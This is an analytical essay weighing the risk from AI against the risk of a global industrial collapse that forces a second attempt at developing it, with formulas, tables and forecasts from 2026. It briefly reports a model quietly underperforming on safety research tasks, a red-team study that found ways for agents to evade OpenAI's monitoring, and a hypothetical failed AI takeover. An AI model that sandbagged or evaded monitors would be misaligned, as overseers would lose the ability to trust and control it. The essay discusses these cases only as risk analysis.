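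Institutions can also outlast the feelings that created them. In a comment on OscarD's essay, Denkenberger warned that a world after a collapse might be more vulnerable to global totalitarianism. A totalitarian government could use schools and censorship to preserve bad values until it had the AI to make them permanent.

### Is today's handling of AI unusually good or bad?

Regression to the mean suggests an answer without a detailed prediction of the recovering world. A student who gets an unusually high mark in one exam will probably get a lower mark in the next, because the first result was partly luck. Similarly, a second attempt at handling AI would probably go worse if today's world is handling it unusually well, and probably better if today's world is handling it unusually badly.

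Let p be the risk of existential catastrophe in the present attempt, and let m be the average risk if history ran many times. Let k be the share of the difference between them that carries over to the second attempt. Then the expected risk of the second attempt is

p₂ = m + k(p − m).

After a short interruption, k would be fairly close to 1, because many of the same people, companies and governments would be involved. After several centuries, it would be close to 0, and the second attempt would be almost a random draw. If p is 10%, m is 20% and k is 0.5, the second attempt has a risk of 15%. If p is 30% instead, the risk is 25%.

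MacAskill thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar and gives no reason for the judgment. To illustrate what it could mean, he supposes a 5% risk from AI the first time and 20% the second time. He also suggests that today's civilization may be unusually good because it is unusually liberal and democratic, but he admits that the case is not very strong and that people have obvious reasons to be biased towards it. People in most periods have probably thought highly of their own values. OscarD points out that only people in an unusually democratic world might think to ask how common democracy is, though the essay leaves open whether that argument works.

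The record of 2026 supports both views. AI development has been much more open than the development of earlier dangerous technologies. The Manhattan Project was secret, and Beckstead notes that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons program. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) publicly reported that one of the company's own models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Governments have also begun to require some openness. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

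The same openness has revealed serious gaps. OpenAI let two outside researchers spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that the researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

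Cooperation between countries has been much weaker. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. AI has no treaty with international inspections, as nuclear weapons have had for more than fifty years. Time is also short. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

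The present attempt looks better than average in who is building AI and how much they disclose, and about average or worse in their pace and their governments' cooperation. A second attempt would probably be somewhat less open, but it might also be slower, at least while chips were scarce. Nobody can say with confidence which difference would matter more, because there has been only one attempt to judge from.

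The cause of the collapse would be evidence of how well the world had been handling AI. A solar storm could strike a well-run world as easily as a badly run one. But if the United States and China destroyed each other's industry in a war over AI, that would suggest the first attempt at developing it had been going badly, and that an average attempt might go better. The war would also leave hatred among the survivors, though, which would do the most harm if AI development resumed soon.

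After 200 years, k would be small. On the earlier figures of a 10% risk now and a 97% chance of recovery, the average attempt would therefore have to be about half as dangerous as the present one for the collapse to break even. Little in the record of 2026 suggests that the present attempt is that much more dangerous than average.

Someone who puts the present risk from AI at 50% needs only a slightly safer second attempt at developing it. They could reasonably expect one if they blame the danger on reckless companies and hostile governments, but not if they think alignment is extremely hard for anyone.

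## What if the collapse came after advanced AI already existed?

A collapse would do more lasting harm if it came after humanity had built advanced AI safely, because it could undo that success and expose a later generation to the same danger. Based on commonly used guesses, this possibility adds one or two percentage points to the total risk of existential catastrophe. The true figure could be lower, because capable AI might prevent a collapse or speed up recovery, and because one success would suggest that alignment was easier than people had feared.

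A collapse would add more risk if it came after people had safely developed advanced AI. Using the earlier figures of a 10% risk from AI, a 97% chance of recovery and a 200-year delay, a collapse before advanced AI raises the total risk from 10% to 14.4%. If people had already come through the arrival of AI and faced almost no further risk, the same collapse would raise it from about zero to 14.4%. Even if developing AI a second time were perfectly safe, the collapse would still add 4.9 percentage points.

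Toby Ord argues in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies* that a catastrophe would destroy more value if it came after the danger from superintelligence had passed. If the future is worth V at that point, it is worth only 0.9V while a 10% risk remains.

William MacAskill calls the extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the man in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill forever. He considers the basic problem "very crisp" and thinks everyone should accept it, whatever they believe about the survivors' values. The logic is hard to dispute, though the size of the risk is open to dispute.

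### How a world with advanced AI could still collapse

MacAskill's draft describes four ways a collapse could happen after advanced AI exists. In one, AI makes it easy to design dangerous pathogens long before anyone has built good defenses against them. He expects even the worst engineered pandemic to be more likely to cause collapse than extinction, because submarine crews, remote islanders and people with rare genetic resistance would probably survive. In another, AI drives an arms race that leaves countries with far more nuclear weapons when a war begins.

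In his third scenario, a group of AI systems tries to seize power and fails, but the fight wrecks the electricity grid. In the last scenario, the collapse is much slower. People ban advanced AI after several frightening near misses while birth rates keep falling, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live in states that can no longer make advanced chips. Simon, a commenter on the draft, doubts that falling birth rates could cause such a collapse, because groups that had more children would gradually replace those that had fewer.

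A failed AI takeover is the scenario that most resembles a global industrial collapse, since it would destroy infrastructure directly and leave many people alive. The survivors would also have good reason to distrust any remaining AI.

### MacAskill's formula

Let p be the chance that the first attempt ends in existential catastrophe, from AI or anything else. If humanity survives, which has a probability of 1 − p, let q be the chance of a later setback that forces it to start again. MacAskill first assumes that civilization always recovers, that only one setback can happen, and that the second attempt is as dangerous as the first. The second attempt then adds (1 − p) × q × p, so the total risk is

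p + (1 − p)qp.

He applies this to Ord's estimate of about 17% for all existential risks over the next century. With q = 10%, the addition is

0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17 ≈ 1.4 percentage points,

which raises the total to 18.4%. Using only the 10% that Ord assigns to AI, the addition is 0.9 points.

MacAskill offers no evidence for his 10% chance of a setback, and the added risk is proportional to it. A 1% chance would add 0.14 percentage points and a 30% chance would add 4.2. Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are also rough. The book warns that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude", as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out. The 1.4 points added to the 17% are much smaller than the uncertainty in that figure.

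Assuming that recovery is certain makes the answer slightly too low. If the chance of recovery is 97%, the addition rises from 1.4 points to 1.6.

The second attempt might be more dangerous than the first, as MacAskill suspects. With his figures of a 5% risk the first time and 20% the second, a 10% chance of a setback adds

0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1.9 percentage points.

He rounds this to 2 points, or 40% of the original risk from AI. So in relative terms, Sisyphus risk matters most to people who are optimistic about the first attempt and pessimistic about the second.

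Setbacks could also happen more than once. Let E be the total chance of eventual catastrophe, counting every future attempt. An attempt fails with probability p. With probability (1 − p)q, it succeeds and a setback follows, which returns civilization to where it began and leaves it facing E again. So

E = p + (1 − p)qE,

and solving for E gives

E = p ÷ [1 − (1 − p)q].

The same reasoning gives the average number of attempts, 1 ÷ [1 − (1 − p)q]. The table uses Ord's 17% for p.

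| Chance of a setback after each success | Total risk with at most one setback | Total risk with unlimited setbacks | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% | 4.0 |

If the chance of a setback is 10%, allowing for any number of repeated setbacks changes almost nothing, because two in a row are very unlikely. Repeated setbacks become a serious problem only if civilization is fragile even after it has succeeded with AI.

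### Could AI prevent a collapse?

Many people expect aligned superintelligence to deal with every other danger. The EA Forum entry *time of perils*, on the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, lists several reasons to expect less risk later. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. On this view, q would be close to zero once the first attempt succeeded.

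Ord says this assumption has often frustrated him over the past 20 years. He suspects it comes partly from Eliezer Yudkowsky's first approach to alignment, which was to create a superintelligent AI that would rule as a sovereign. If that plan had worked, the AI really would have taken care of the other risks.

MacAskill thinks the transition to such protection could be slow and incomplete. Several governments that distrust one another might control superintelligent systems. AI could help them detect a new disease, but it could also make biological weapons cheaper. The first few decades after advanced AI arrives could therefore still be dangerous, even if each system did what its owner wanted.

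Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a more specific objection in *All of Tom_Davidson's Comments + Replies*. He points out that a pandemic can't kill AI systems or robots, which need mining and energy but no farms. A very small number of systems could also hold the tacit knowledge of nearly every profession. He therefore thinks 10% is too high, and that a pandemic could cause a setback only if it came before robots reached human level.

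The argument that automation would make a collapse less likely is convincing for pandemics. If robots could keep the power stations and water pumps running, sick workers staying at home would not set off a chain of failures. The argument is much weaker for an electromagnetic pulse, a cyberattack or a war between AI-equipped armies, because these destroy or disable the machines. A society that had left its maintenance to robots for thirty years might then have few people who could do the work by hand, so a collapse could be less likely but more severe.

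Space settlements would be another form of protection. Simon argues that the risk of losing everything would fall sharply once humanity had settlements that could not cause one another to collapse. If two settlements each had a 10% chance of collapse from unrelated causes, the chance of both collapsing would be only 1%. But the settlements would have to be self-sufficient, which could take a long time even with advanced AI.

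MacAskill agrees that settling space could be slow. He estimates that civilization's energy use could double about 40 times before it had to expand beyond the solar system. Those doublings might take decades even if industry grew explosively, and would take about 1,400 years at 2% growth a year. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars could come much sooner, but an engineered disease or hostile software might still reach it from Earth.

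MacAskill also sees a modest advantage in having one broadly trusted coalition control the leading AI and much of the world's military power, because fewer governments could then start a global war. Simon replies that rulers without foreign rivals might treat their own people worse and provoke more unrest. Another commenter warns that nuclear-armed governments might attack first to stop anyone from gaining that much control, even if they expected the new rulers to be benevolent. Such an attack could itself cause a global collapse.

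Stability is also not always good. If a cruel government had used AI to entrench itself, a collapse might give later generations a chance to escape it, though the collapse would do terrible harm. MacAskill expects collapses to happen more often in free, decentralized societies than in tightly controlled ones. If he is right, a collapse would more often destroy a world worth keeping.

### Could survivors keep aligned AI running?

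People would not have to face the danger again if some aligned systems survived and stayed in use. Davidson thinks survivors would try hard to save the model weights of a superintelligent system and would very likely succeed. For the first couple of decades, they could run the AI on existing hardware and ask it for advice. It could help them move the weights to more durable storage, then work out the minimum they would need to repair or manufacture to keep a few systems running indefinitely.

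MacAskill is pessimistic about stored files because he assumes that people return to abandoned data centers after decades, whereas Davidson assumes that someone keeps maintaining them. People who use a system every day would notice a failing drive while they could still copy it.

Survivors could plausibly keep an advanced AI running on salvaged chips for several decades, but beyond a century or so they would probably have to make new ones. If the AI fits on one server with eight H100s, and chips fail permanently at the 9% annual rate suggested by Meta's training run, survivors would have to start with about 900 chips to have eight working after 50 years. They would need about 100,000 for 100 years and more than a billion for 200 years, which is far more than the world has. These figures may be too high because unused spares would probably fail more slowly, but a superintelligent system could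 also need much more than one server.

Superintelligent advice would help most with that step. An AI that knew every process could replace specialists who had died, but not the missing lithography machines, pure chemicals or customers.

Survivors would also have to want a surviving AI's help. After a failed AI takeover, they might destroy every system they could find, including aligned ones, because they couldn't easily tell which were aligned. They would have much less reason to do this after a pandemic. Whoever controlled the last working superintelligence could also use it to rule everyone else instead of helping them rebuild.

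Even if every AI system were lost, survivors would know much more about building advanced AI than survivors of an earlier collapse. Suppose the first advanced AI took 10²⁸ operations to train, and methods then improved 3-fold a year for five years. Training an equally capable system would take 10²⁸ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice as many as GPT-4 took. Roughly 26,000 Nvidia V100 chips from 2017 could do that in a year. Nobody knows how much compute the first advanced AI will take, but survivors who still knew the methods would not have to discover them or wait for the most advanced chip factories, so the danger could return sooner.

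### Is the danger a matter of chance or of ignorance?

MacAskill's formulas treat each attempt like a new toss of a biased coin. Simon objects that alignment may instead be like a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nobody has checked which. The first toss is uncertain, but if it lands heads, every later toss will too. Similarly, if alignment is either solvable with ordinary methods or practically impossible, and people don't know which, then one success shows that it is solvable. A second attempt would carry no risk from alignment being impossible.

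Ord calls this "a key point". He adds that the distinction often makes no difference to a decision about a single attempt, because a 10% risk counts the same whether it comes from chance or ignorance. It matters only when there could be another attempt. He also thinks the real situation is usually a mixture of the two, in which people are unsure what the chance is.

A mixture is easy to work through. Suppose there is a 90% probability that alignment is easy and each attempt has a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a 10% probability that it is hard and each attempt has a 55% chance. The overall risk of the first attempt is

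0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 55% = 10%.

Now suppose the first attempt succeeds. Success was less likely if alignment was hard, so the probability that it is hard falls from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.45) ÷ 0.90 = 5%.

The risk of the second attempt is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 55% = 7.5%.

The next table compares this with pure chance and pure ignorance, using a 10% chance of a setback.

| Source of the 10% risk | Risk of the second attempt after one success | Addition to total risk |
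|---|---|---|
| Pure chance: every attempt has a 10% risk | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Mixture: the risk is 5% or 55% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Pure ignorance: alignment always works or always fails | 0% | None |

In general, if V is now the variance of the possible risks (a measure of how widely they are spread), the risk after one success is

p − V ÷ (1 − p).

With pure chance there is no spread and nothing to subtract. The more the possible risks differ, the more people learn from surviving once.

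The effect can be much larger for a pessimist. If alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% risk of catastrophe per attempt, or hard, with a 90% risk, the first attempt has a 50% chance of catastrophe. One success cuts the risk of the second to 18%. People who fear AI because they think alignment may be impossible should therefore worry less about a second attempt after a success than they would if each attempt carried an independent 50% risk.

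MacAskill accepts the argument that the repeated risk from misaligned AI should be lower than the original one, but he points out that the argument also reduces the value of safety work today. If alignment is bound to succeed or bound to fail, nobody's efforts can change the outcome, so someone deciding what to work on should concentrate on the cases in between. Another commenter disagrees about the case where AI will turn out well whatever anyone does, because other catastrophes then become the main threat to a good future and preventing them matters more.

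MacAskill's answer helps in choosing what to work on, but it does not restore his original estimate of the total risk. He also notes that the risk from engineered pandemics seems to come more from chance than from ignorance, so surviving them once is less reassuring about the next time. AI accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points in Ord's risk estimate. If those 10 points came purely from ignorance and the other 7 purely from chance, a 10% chance of a setback would add about 0.6 points instead of 1.4.

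The argument also holds only to the extent that the second attempt resembles the first. Success the first time might show that alignment is possible for one kind of AI, built by careful people who had time to test it, but it would be weaker evidence about a different design built in a hurry by a military government. Survivors who knew that their ancestors had succeeded might even take less care.

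Peter Salib, another commenter, thinks people who rebuilt capable AI would probably rediscover alignment too. If he is right, success would be easy to repeat even if the old records were lost.

### Would a setback of ten years be enough?

MacAskill counts only catastrophes that set civilization's technology back at least 100 years. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, thinks that threshold is too high, because even a ten-year setback could make the world repeat much of the dangerous period, and smaller catastrophes are more likely than larger ones.

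OscarD suggests asking whether a society that has built aligned superintelligence loses every copy of it, instead of counting the years of progress lost. People who lost 100 years of progress 150 years after solving alignment might still have the solution, but they might not if they lost ten years of progress five years after solving it.

Short setbacks would be more common than long ones, but the second attempt after a short one would probably be safer because many of the same experts would still be alive. Suppose a 100-year setback has a 2% chance of happening and is followed by a second attempt with a 17% risk, while a ten-year setback has a 10% chance and is followed by an attempt with a 3% risk. If the first attempt also carries a 17% risk, the longer setback adds 0.28 percentage points to the total risk and the shorter one adds 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they show that smaller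 catastrophes could matter about as much as larger ones.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that a ten-year setback needs more detailed study than a return to farming, because its effects depend on exactly what is lost. Losing chip factories but keeping alignment researchers would be very different from the reverse.

### Models of repeated collapse

A 2022 forum post, *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, treats repeated collapse in more detail. It uses Markov chains, which assign a probability to each move from one state of the world to another. The states range from extinction and a bare struggle for survival through preindustrial and industrial society to the "time of perils", when civilization has weapons that could bring it down. Beyond that are settlements on several planets and finally in several star systems. The post counts only the last state as success.

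In its simplest version, the odds are the same after every collapse. This is close to MacAskill's formula with unlimited setbacks, except that in the post, civilization can also get stuck or die out before it rebuilds industry.

In the second version, the odds change with the number of collapses. Each civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to extract, and recycling recovers only part of what it leaves behind. The author expects coal and other fossil fuels to help the first recovery but probably not later ones, and thinks reserves of phosphorus, which farmers need for fertilizer, could run out around the second or third recovery. However, the odds might improve at first if survivors became more cautious about harmful technology.

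Suppose the first attempt has a 10% risk, and the risk of each later attempt is 10 percentage points higher than the last. If every success has a 10% chance of being followed by a setback, the total risk is 12.0%, compared with 11.0% if the odds stay constant. If the chance of a setback is 50%, the total is 28.2% instead of 18.2%. Worsening odds therefore matter much more if civilization is fragile.

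How fast the odds worsen also affects what survivors should inherit. If civilization has only a few chances because resources run out, saving those resources for later attempts could be more useful than speeding up the first recovery. A disease that left mines, metals and buildings intact would then do less long-term damage than a nuclear war that destroyed them. If civilization had hundreds of chances, a small but lasting harm, such as accumulated toxic metals, could add up over all of them.

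The third version follows the time of perils year by year, so it can include the small setbacks that interest Cotton-Barratt. In the post's example, each year carries a 0.2% risk of a major collapse, so an economic depression that sets progress back ten years lowers the chance of getting through safely by about 2%. If a collapse would reduce the chance of eventual success by 20%, the depression reduces the value of the long-term future by 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%. These numbers are meant only as a rough illustration.

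All three versions cover AI only briefly. They treat a takeover by misaligned AI as equivalent to extinction, and have no separate state for a world that has aligned AI but has not yet settled other planets. They therefore can't represent the loss of aligned systems in such a world, the event at the center of MacAskill's argument. Arepo, who made a calculator for repeated collapses, replied to MacAskill's draft that users could mentally replace its "multiplanetary" state with "post-AGI". This change makes the two approaches more alike, but users still have to supply the chance that AI prevents a collapse, survives one or speeds up recovery.

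*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* is deliberately vague about AI. Its author notes that other people have studied AI risk much more thoroughly, and that the models should allow for AI being harder to build or less transformative than most estimates assume. The author also acknowledges that very successful or unsuccessful AI safety work could change the whole analysis.

The models also leave out what people would learn from surviving. If humanity reached its hundredth civilization without dying out or settling the stars, people would have good reason to think both outcomes were unlikely in any one attempt. The author considered including such updates but decided against it, because the models are meant to guide choices with today's information. That is sensible for evidence that nobody can foresee. But people can already work out what they would learn from a success with AI, as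 the 5% and 55% example shows, so a model that leaves this out will overstate the danger of trying again.

### Where the world stands in late 2026

A collapse in late 2026 would fall between the cases before and after advanced AI. Advanced AI does not yet exist, and nobody knows how to align it reliably, so the world would have no alignment solution to lose. But people would already know a great deal about how to build something dangerous.

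MacAskill's simple model cannot represent this because it treats alignment as either solved or unsolved. In an exchange with Cotton-Barratt, he conceded that losing a half-finished solution would also be "a really big deal", for similar reasons.

A collapse would add more risk the more of the danger people had already survived. Suppose again that the first attempt carries a 10% risk and a collapse leads to a total risk of 14.4%. A collapse at the start of the attempt would add 4.4 percentage points. If people had survived half of the danger, they would still face a risk of about 5.1%, so a collapse would add 9.3 points. If they had survived all of it, a collapse would add the full 14.4 points.

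In late 2026, the world is probably much nearer the beginning by this measure. Most of the feared danger comes from systems more capable than today's, so little of it has passed. Surviving until now is also weak evidence about whether alignment is easy or hard. If the hard part begins only when AI outperforms the people checking it, the world would look much the same so far in either case.

The protections that Davidson describes are mostly missing too. Today's models could not restart a chip industry by themselves, and robots could not do most of the physical work. Practical safety experience would be easier to lose than training methods, so the next builders could inherit most of the methods for making powerful AI before anyone had shown that those methods were safe.

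## How should this change the comparison between the two risks?

If advanced AI is only a few years away, the possibility of an industrial collapse should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk from AI, because a collapse is unlikely to come first. That possibility matters more to people who think AI is decades away, or who doubt that AI would protect the world from later disasters. If common guesses are right, lowering the chance of a later setback by one percentage point is worth about a tenth as much as lowering the risk from AI by one point, though it might be much cheaper.

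### A comparison that kept the two risks apart

In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether a donor would do more for the long-term future by preparing for a loss of industry or by funding AI safety. They chose AI for the comparison because it had a reputation as the greatest existential risk, so a result in favor of preparation would make a strong case for it.

They built a separate submodel for each risk. Each submodel takes a range for each input, such as the yearly chance of a collapse, draws values from those ranges thousands of times, and produces a spread of possible benefits per dollar. They ran the industry submodel with two sets of inputs, one mostly from Denkenberger and a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco, and the other from Sandberg.

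| Mean estimate | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a near-total loss of global industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that about $30 million of preparation would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Years that the preparations stay useful | 25 | 20 |

With either set of inputs, the authors were at least about 99% confident that the next dollar would do more good in preparing for a loss of industry than in AI safety. For the last dollar of the full program, their confidence was 88% with the first set and 50% with the second.

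The 16% figure is less reliable than it looks. The audience had just heard a presentation on the subject and chose from four broad ranges, the highest of which was 10% to 100%. The authors recorded every answer in that range as 30%. Half the audience chose that range, so those answers contribute 15 of the 16 percentage points. If the authors had used the middle of the range, 55%, the mean would have been above 27%.

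The yearly chances are also judgments. The authors knew of no numerical estimates for several simultaneous electromagnetic pulses, a global cyberattack or a pandemic that stops industry. The two mean estimates differ by a factor of more than three, but the medians are close, at about 0.1% and 0.09%. Denkenberger's estimates ranged from 0.01% to 1%, and the high end pulls up his mean. He and Sandberg mostly disagreed about how likely it is that the danger is much greater than it seems.

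The bigger problem for this question is that neither submodel uses the other's results. The authors combine the two only at the end, when they divide one benefit per dollar by the other. The estimated value of preparing for a collapse therefore doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives, and the estimated value of AI safety doesn't depend on the chance of a collapse. The authors mention a delay to AI and a deliberate blackout to stop an AI, but they include neither in the calculation.

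AI forecasters have made the same simplification by leaving out other catastrophes. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would outperform the best programmers at AI companies, explicitly assuming that no solar flare, pandemic, nuclear war or similar catastrophe interfered.

### If the collapse came first

At the study's two yearly chances, the probability of a global collapse within five years is

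1 − 0.9991⁵ ≈ 0.45% or 1 − 0.997⁵ ≈ 1.5%.

On the earlier figures, a collapse before advanced AI raises the total risk of existential catastrophe by 4.4 percentage points, from 10% to 14.4%, if the second attempt is as dangerous as the first. Multiplying 4.4 by these probabilities of collapse gives 0.02 to 0.07 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% and expects AI in five years would therefore raise that estimate to between 10.02% and 10.07%, a change far smaller than the uncertainty about the risk from AI.

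The 4.4-point figure is based on a 200-year delay and a 97% chance of recovery. Using the study's long-term losses of 7% and 16% instead gives 0.03 to 0.21 points. A 20-year interruption with a 99% chance of recovery would add 1.1 points if it happened, so the correction would be about a quarter as large as the original.

The correction stays small even for someone who expects the second attempt to be much safer. Suppose the first attempt carries a 50% risk and the second only 25%. A collapse would then lower the total risk by about 21 points, but with a 1.5% chance of collapse, the correction is only 0.3 points. However risky or safe the second attempt is, the correction can't be larger than the chance of a collapse.

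The deaths matter much more. If a collapse killed 3 billion people, a 0.45% to 1.5% chance of one would mean 13 to 45 million expected deaths, regardless of its effect on AI.

The longer AI takes to arrive, the more likely a collapse is to come first, and forecasts from 2026 differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

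The table applies the two yearly chances to these dates, counting from the end of 2026.

| Advanced AI arrives by the end of | Chance that a collapse comes first | Addition to total risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.09–0.3% | 0.004–0.01 |
| 2031 | 0.45–1.5% | 0.02–0.07 |
| 2039 | 1.2–3.8% | 0.05–0.17 |
| 2050 | 2.1–7.0% | 0.09–0.31 |
| 2065 | 3.5–11% | 0.15–0.49 |

If AI arrives in 2050, the addition is four to five times as large as in the five-year case. It is still tiny compared with a 10% risk from AI, though by then a collapse would be a serious possibility in its own right.

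The later dates look less plausible than they did when the experts gave them. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours. The short forecast is also uncertain, because its biggest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

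Smaller disasters are more likely to interrupt AI development soon enough to matter. Denkenberger and colleagues also considered the loss of a tenth of the world's industry, with mean yearly chances of 3% and 0.4%, or about 14% and 2% over five years. A loss of that size could disrupt chip factories or leave rival governments racing to develop AI with their remaining resources. But its long-term harm is even harder to estimate. The first set of inputs puts this harm at 13%, a figure taken from a survey about a 10% food shortfall rather than a loss of industry. Sandberg's figure is 0.4%.

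### If AI came first

The view that aligned AI would deal with every other danger depends on many assumptions. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) breaks one version of this view into 18 premises, including that no other disaster is bound to wipe out humanity before aligned AI arrives, that such AI could solve the remaining existential risks, and that it could keep them solved. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true and they were all independent, the chance that all 18 were true would be only 15%. They aren't independent, and Bernard acknowledges that the view may not need every one, but it would still be rash to assume that AI would end the danger of collapse.

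Suppose the yearly chance of a collapse is 0.3% before advanced AI. After a successful first attempt, AI might cut that chance tenfold, to 0.03%, or raise it tenfold, to 3%. A collapse after that would add the full 14.4 points to the total risk. Weighted by the 90% chance that the first attempt succeeds, the possibility of a collapse in the following ten years adds 0.04 points if AI lowers the yearly chance and 3.4 points if AI raises it.

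These tenfold changes are invented, but they show that AI's effect on the chance of collapse could matter far more than whether a collapse comes first.

They also change how other risks compare with one another. Toby Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 0.1%. William MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that civilization develops advanced AI and is then set back by a nuclear war, and a 10% existential risk when it develops advanced AI again. Together these add about 0.5 percentage points of existential risk, five times the direct risk. MacAskill gives no evidence for the 5%, but even a 1% chance of such a setback would double Ord's figure.

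The timing also affects the value of preparing. The first set of inputs assumes that preparations stay useful for 25 years. If advanced AI arrives after five years, 20 of those years come afterwards. Suppose the yearly chance of a collapse would otherwise stay the same, and compare the value of the preparations with their value if AI arrived only after the full 25 years:

- If aligned AI prevented every later collapse, only the first five years would count, and the preparations would be worth a fifth as much.
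- If AI left the chance of collapse unchanged and every attempt at AI were equally dangerous, they would be worth about two and a half times as much.
- If one success showed that alignment always works, they would be worth the same.

In the second case, a collapse before AI adds 4.4 points. A collapse afterwards adds 14.4 × 0.9 = 13.0 points, because the first attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding. The calculation is then (5 × 4.4 + 20 × 13.0) ÷ (25 × 4.4) ≈ 2.6. In the third case, the second attempt carries no risk from AI, so a later collapse adds 4.9 × 0.9 = 4.4 points, the same as an early one.

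### Is it better to prevent a setback or an AI catastrophe?

MacAskill compared the two by asking how much the total risk would fall if somebody cut each by the same small number of percentage points. As before, p is the chance that an attempt at AI ends in existential catastrophe, and q is the chance that a setback follows a success. Using his formula for unlimited setbacks, he found that a cut in q is worth

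p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)

times as much as an equal cut in p. If both are 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or one tenth. The full formula confirms it. Lowering p from 10% to 9% reduces the total risk from 11.0% to 9.9%, whereas lowering q by the same amount reduces it only to 10.9%.

The factor p(1 − p) appears because preventing a setback changes the outcome only if the first attempt would have succeeded and a later one would have failed. That combination is most likely when p is 50%. If q is still 10%, a cut in q is then worth 28% as much as an equal cut in p. At p = 90%, it is again worth a tenth as much, because the first attempt would rarely succeed. The 1 − q appears because surviving the first attempt is worth less if a setback is likely to follow. A cut in q is worth more than an equal cut in p only when a setback is very likely, with q above 75% if p is 50% and above 91% if p is 10%.

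MacAskill's formula assumes that civilization always recovers. With a 97% chance of recovery and a 200-year delay, cutting q is worth about a seventh as much as cutting p, instead of a tenth.

Equal cuts need not be equally hard to make. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that going from 20% to 10% may be harder than going from 2% to 1%, even though both halve the risk. If a given effort removes the same fraction of each risk, instead of the same number of points, the ratio becomes

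q(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q).

At q = 10%, this is 10% if p is 10%, 5.6% if p is 50% and 1.1% if p is 90%. So as p rises from 10% to 50%, preventing setbacks becomes more important by one measure and less important by the other. Anyone who uses MacAskill's result has to decide which measure better describes the available work.

The comparison also depends on what the work costs. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that people had spent less than $100,000 directly on preparing for a loss of industry, and assumed $3 billion for AI safety. They also assumed that each doubling of the money spent on a problem does the same amount of good. One more doubling would then cost $100,000 for preparation and $3 billion for AI safety, which is 30,000 times as much. This assumption explains much of their 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on preparation. It is reasonable to expect the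 first work on a neglected problem to be the cheapest, but the first $100,000 of additional spending might achieve very little.

Their inputs also give a rough idea of what the whole program might achieve. With the first set, there is a 7.2% chance of a collapse within 25 years, a 16% loss if it happens, and preparation that prevents 40% of the loss:

0.072 × 0.16 × 0.40 ≈ 0.46 percentage points.

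With Sandberg's inputs, the same calculation over 20 years gives about 0.004 points. For the same money, AI safety work would have to lower total risk by nearly half a point to match the first estimate, but by less than a hundredth of a point to match the second. The choice of inputs changes the estimate by a factor of more than 100, so it matters much more than MacAskill's one tenth.

### Who should give more weight to collapse, and who less?

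People have reason to give collapse more weight if they think advanced AI is decades away, because a collapse then has more time to come first. The same is true if they expect advanced AI to spread weapons among rival governments, doubt that civilization would recover, or think a successful first attempt would owe a lot to luck, since the next builders might not be so lucky.

Someone who expects AI within a year or two and thinks it would soon make other disasters preventable should give collapse less weight. So should someone who thinks survivors could keep aligned systems running, or that one success would show alignment to be easy. Someone who thinks the first attempt will almost certainly fail should concentrate on that attempt, because a later setback would have no success to undo.

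The comparison is simpler for people who mainly want to prevent deaths in the near future. If AI arrives in five years, a 10% chance that it kills everyone means 830 million expected deaths, far more than the 13 to 45 million expected from a collapse in the same period. Collapse would be the larger threat only for someone who put the risk from AI below about 0.2%, using Sandberg's estimate of the yearly chance of collapse, or about 0.5%, using Denkenberger's.

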